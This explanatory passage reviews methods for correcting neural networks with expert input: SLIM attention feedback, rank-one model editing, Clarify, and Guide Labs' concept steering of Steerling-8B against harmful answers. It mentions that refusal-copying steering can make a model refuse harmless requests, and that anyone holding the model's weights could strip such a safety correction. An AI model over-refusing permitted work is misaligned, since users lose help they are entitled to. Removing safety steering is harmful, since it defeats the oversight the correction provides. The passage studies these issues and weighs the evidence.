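The advantage disappeared when each detector began with ten labelled pictures, with advice adding 0.63 points and labels adding 0.88. A model trained on more varied pictures probably has fewer misleading associations for advice to correct. Advice could still help a network that has learned a strong shortcut from thousands of examples, because more examples from the same source would only repeat the shortcut.

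The second experiment used a website that recommends research papers. Users could ask for more or fewer papers on a term such as "BERT", the name of a language model. In a simulation based on the site's logs, this advice improved the recommendations, but not significantly more than a similar number of extra paper ratings did. In a separate study with 21 people, users reported more trust and control when they could give advice, but their recommendations did not improve significantly. Lee and colleagues rightly call the evidence mixed.

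### Asking only yes or no

In *SLIM* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a person looks at a heatmap of the network's attention and gives only a yes or no on whether it covers the right part of the picture.

1. The software groups pictures with similar content and similar attention.
2. A person judges the most typical picture in each group.
3. The software extends the answers to similar pictures and discards those where the attention is probably wrong.
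4. It uses the heatmaps to separate features of the object from features of its surroundings, then samples a varied mixture of the two.
5. It refits the network's last layer on this sample.

On Waterbirds, guiding with 40 expert answers reached 91.0 percent accuracy in the worst group, compared with 89.6 percent for last-layer retraining with group labels for all 1,199 held-out pictures. The retraining itself used about 120 pictures, similar in size to guiding's larger audit sets.

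The lead over last-layer retraining is uncertain. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 92.9 percent for their own method on this benchmark, which would put it ahead. The result also depends on the size of the final sample. Using 10 percent of the held-out pictures gave 91.0 percent, but using 5, 12 and 15 percent gave 84.2, 87.6 and 86.8 percent.

The evidence on annotation effort is stronger. In tests with crowd workers, judging the attention on a bird picture took 4.5 seconds on average and naming the background took 4.9 seconds, so 40 attention judgments would take about three minutes. Workers also agreed more often about attention, with 95 percent giving the most common answer, compared with 82 percent for backgrounds. With only 10 answers, though, worst-group accuracy was 78.9 percent and varied widely between runs.

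A radiologist would need longer to judge an X-ray. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss shortcuts such as colour or lighting. The method also relies on heatmaps, which can highlight a watermark that the network does not use. The answers may therefore help mainly by producing a better-balanced sample, which would fit Hill and colleagues' findings.

These studies give little reason to think that an expert's time is generally better spent on importance scores than on labels. If a hospital already suspects that its network relies on image tags, finding labelled X-rays without tags is probably the better first step. Importance scores are more promising when such examples are too rare to fit a new final layer, or when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

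### Editing a rule or describing a mistake

Model editing also corrects a trained network without annotating features. Santurkar and colleagues (2021) used it to rewrite a classifier's prediction rules. Adebayo considers it similar in principle to guiding, because the developer locates an unwanted behaviour and changes the network to remove it. The edit is a rank-one update that adds uvᵀ to a layer's weights, as in the edit by Yang and colleagues described earlier. For an input h, this changes the layer's output by (v · h)u. Suppose v is (0, 1). An input of (4, 2) changes the output by 2u, while an input of (4, 0) leaves it unchanged. If the second number is nonzero only when an X-ray has a hospital tag, the edit affects only tagged X-rays. If it is also nonzero when there are signs of pneumonia, the edit can damage correct diagnoses.

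Editing therefore suits a fault that someone can already demonstrate. It doesn't need a concept library or an annotated audit set, but it also doesn't search for unknown shortcuts or wrong training labels. Adebayo notes that researchers have extended the approach to large language models with intriguing results.

*Clarify* (2024) lets a user correct an image classifier in plain language. The user looks at pictures the model got right and pictures it got wrong, then briefly describes the pattern behind the mistakes, such as "birds on land". Software finds the matching training pictures and uses them to adjust the training. One phrase can cover thousands of pictures, so this is far less work than scoring concepts one example at a time. But the user has to notice the pattern, and the software has to recognise it from the description, which could be difficult with subtle signs on an X-ray.

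### Steering concepts in a language model

Guide Labs, a company that Adebayo co-founded, builds named concepts into a language model from the start instead of carving them out afterwards. Its Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the June announcement of a technical report, describes how the model splits its internal state h into three parts before predicting the next piece of text:

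$$h \approx \hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon$$

The first part, k̂, contains concepts the company labelled in the training data, û contains concepts the model found during training, and ε is the residual. The final layer is linear, so the software can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to a prediction. The company's labels came from an automated system that annotated more than a trillion tokens, or pieces of text, with over 33,000 concepts.

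Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) describes two ways to use these concepts to prevent harmful answers. A developer can suppress the concepts that were active in a harmful answer. The developer can also copy the pattern of concepts behind a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", and impose it on the model when it receives a harmful request.

Guide Labs tested guiding and fine-tuning on requests about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. Guiding reduced the share of requests that produced harmful answers from 80 to 29 percent without changing the model's parameters. The company says this beats fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples.

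That comparison is weak because the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA-8B, not Steerling-8B. The two models differ in training data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction method. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B on the same examples would be a fairer test. A rate of 29 percent would still be far too high for a public service.

A model steered by copying a refusal can avoid harmful answers by refusing too much, so a useful test would also count how often it refuses harmless requests. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has concentrated on safety applications and has only begun to test how reliable the method is.

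Unlike guiding, steering changes the model's behaviour only while the software applies it. This makes a bad correction easy to undo, but someone with a copy of the model could also remove a good one.

The June announcement gives no new rates of harmful answers. It reports that the concept-based design carried a small penalty that stayed fixed as models grew, with training losses improving at the same pace as those of ordinary models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. A bank can apply carving to a network it already uses, but it would have to train a new network to use the concept-based design.
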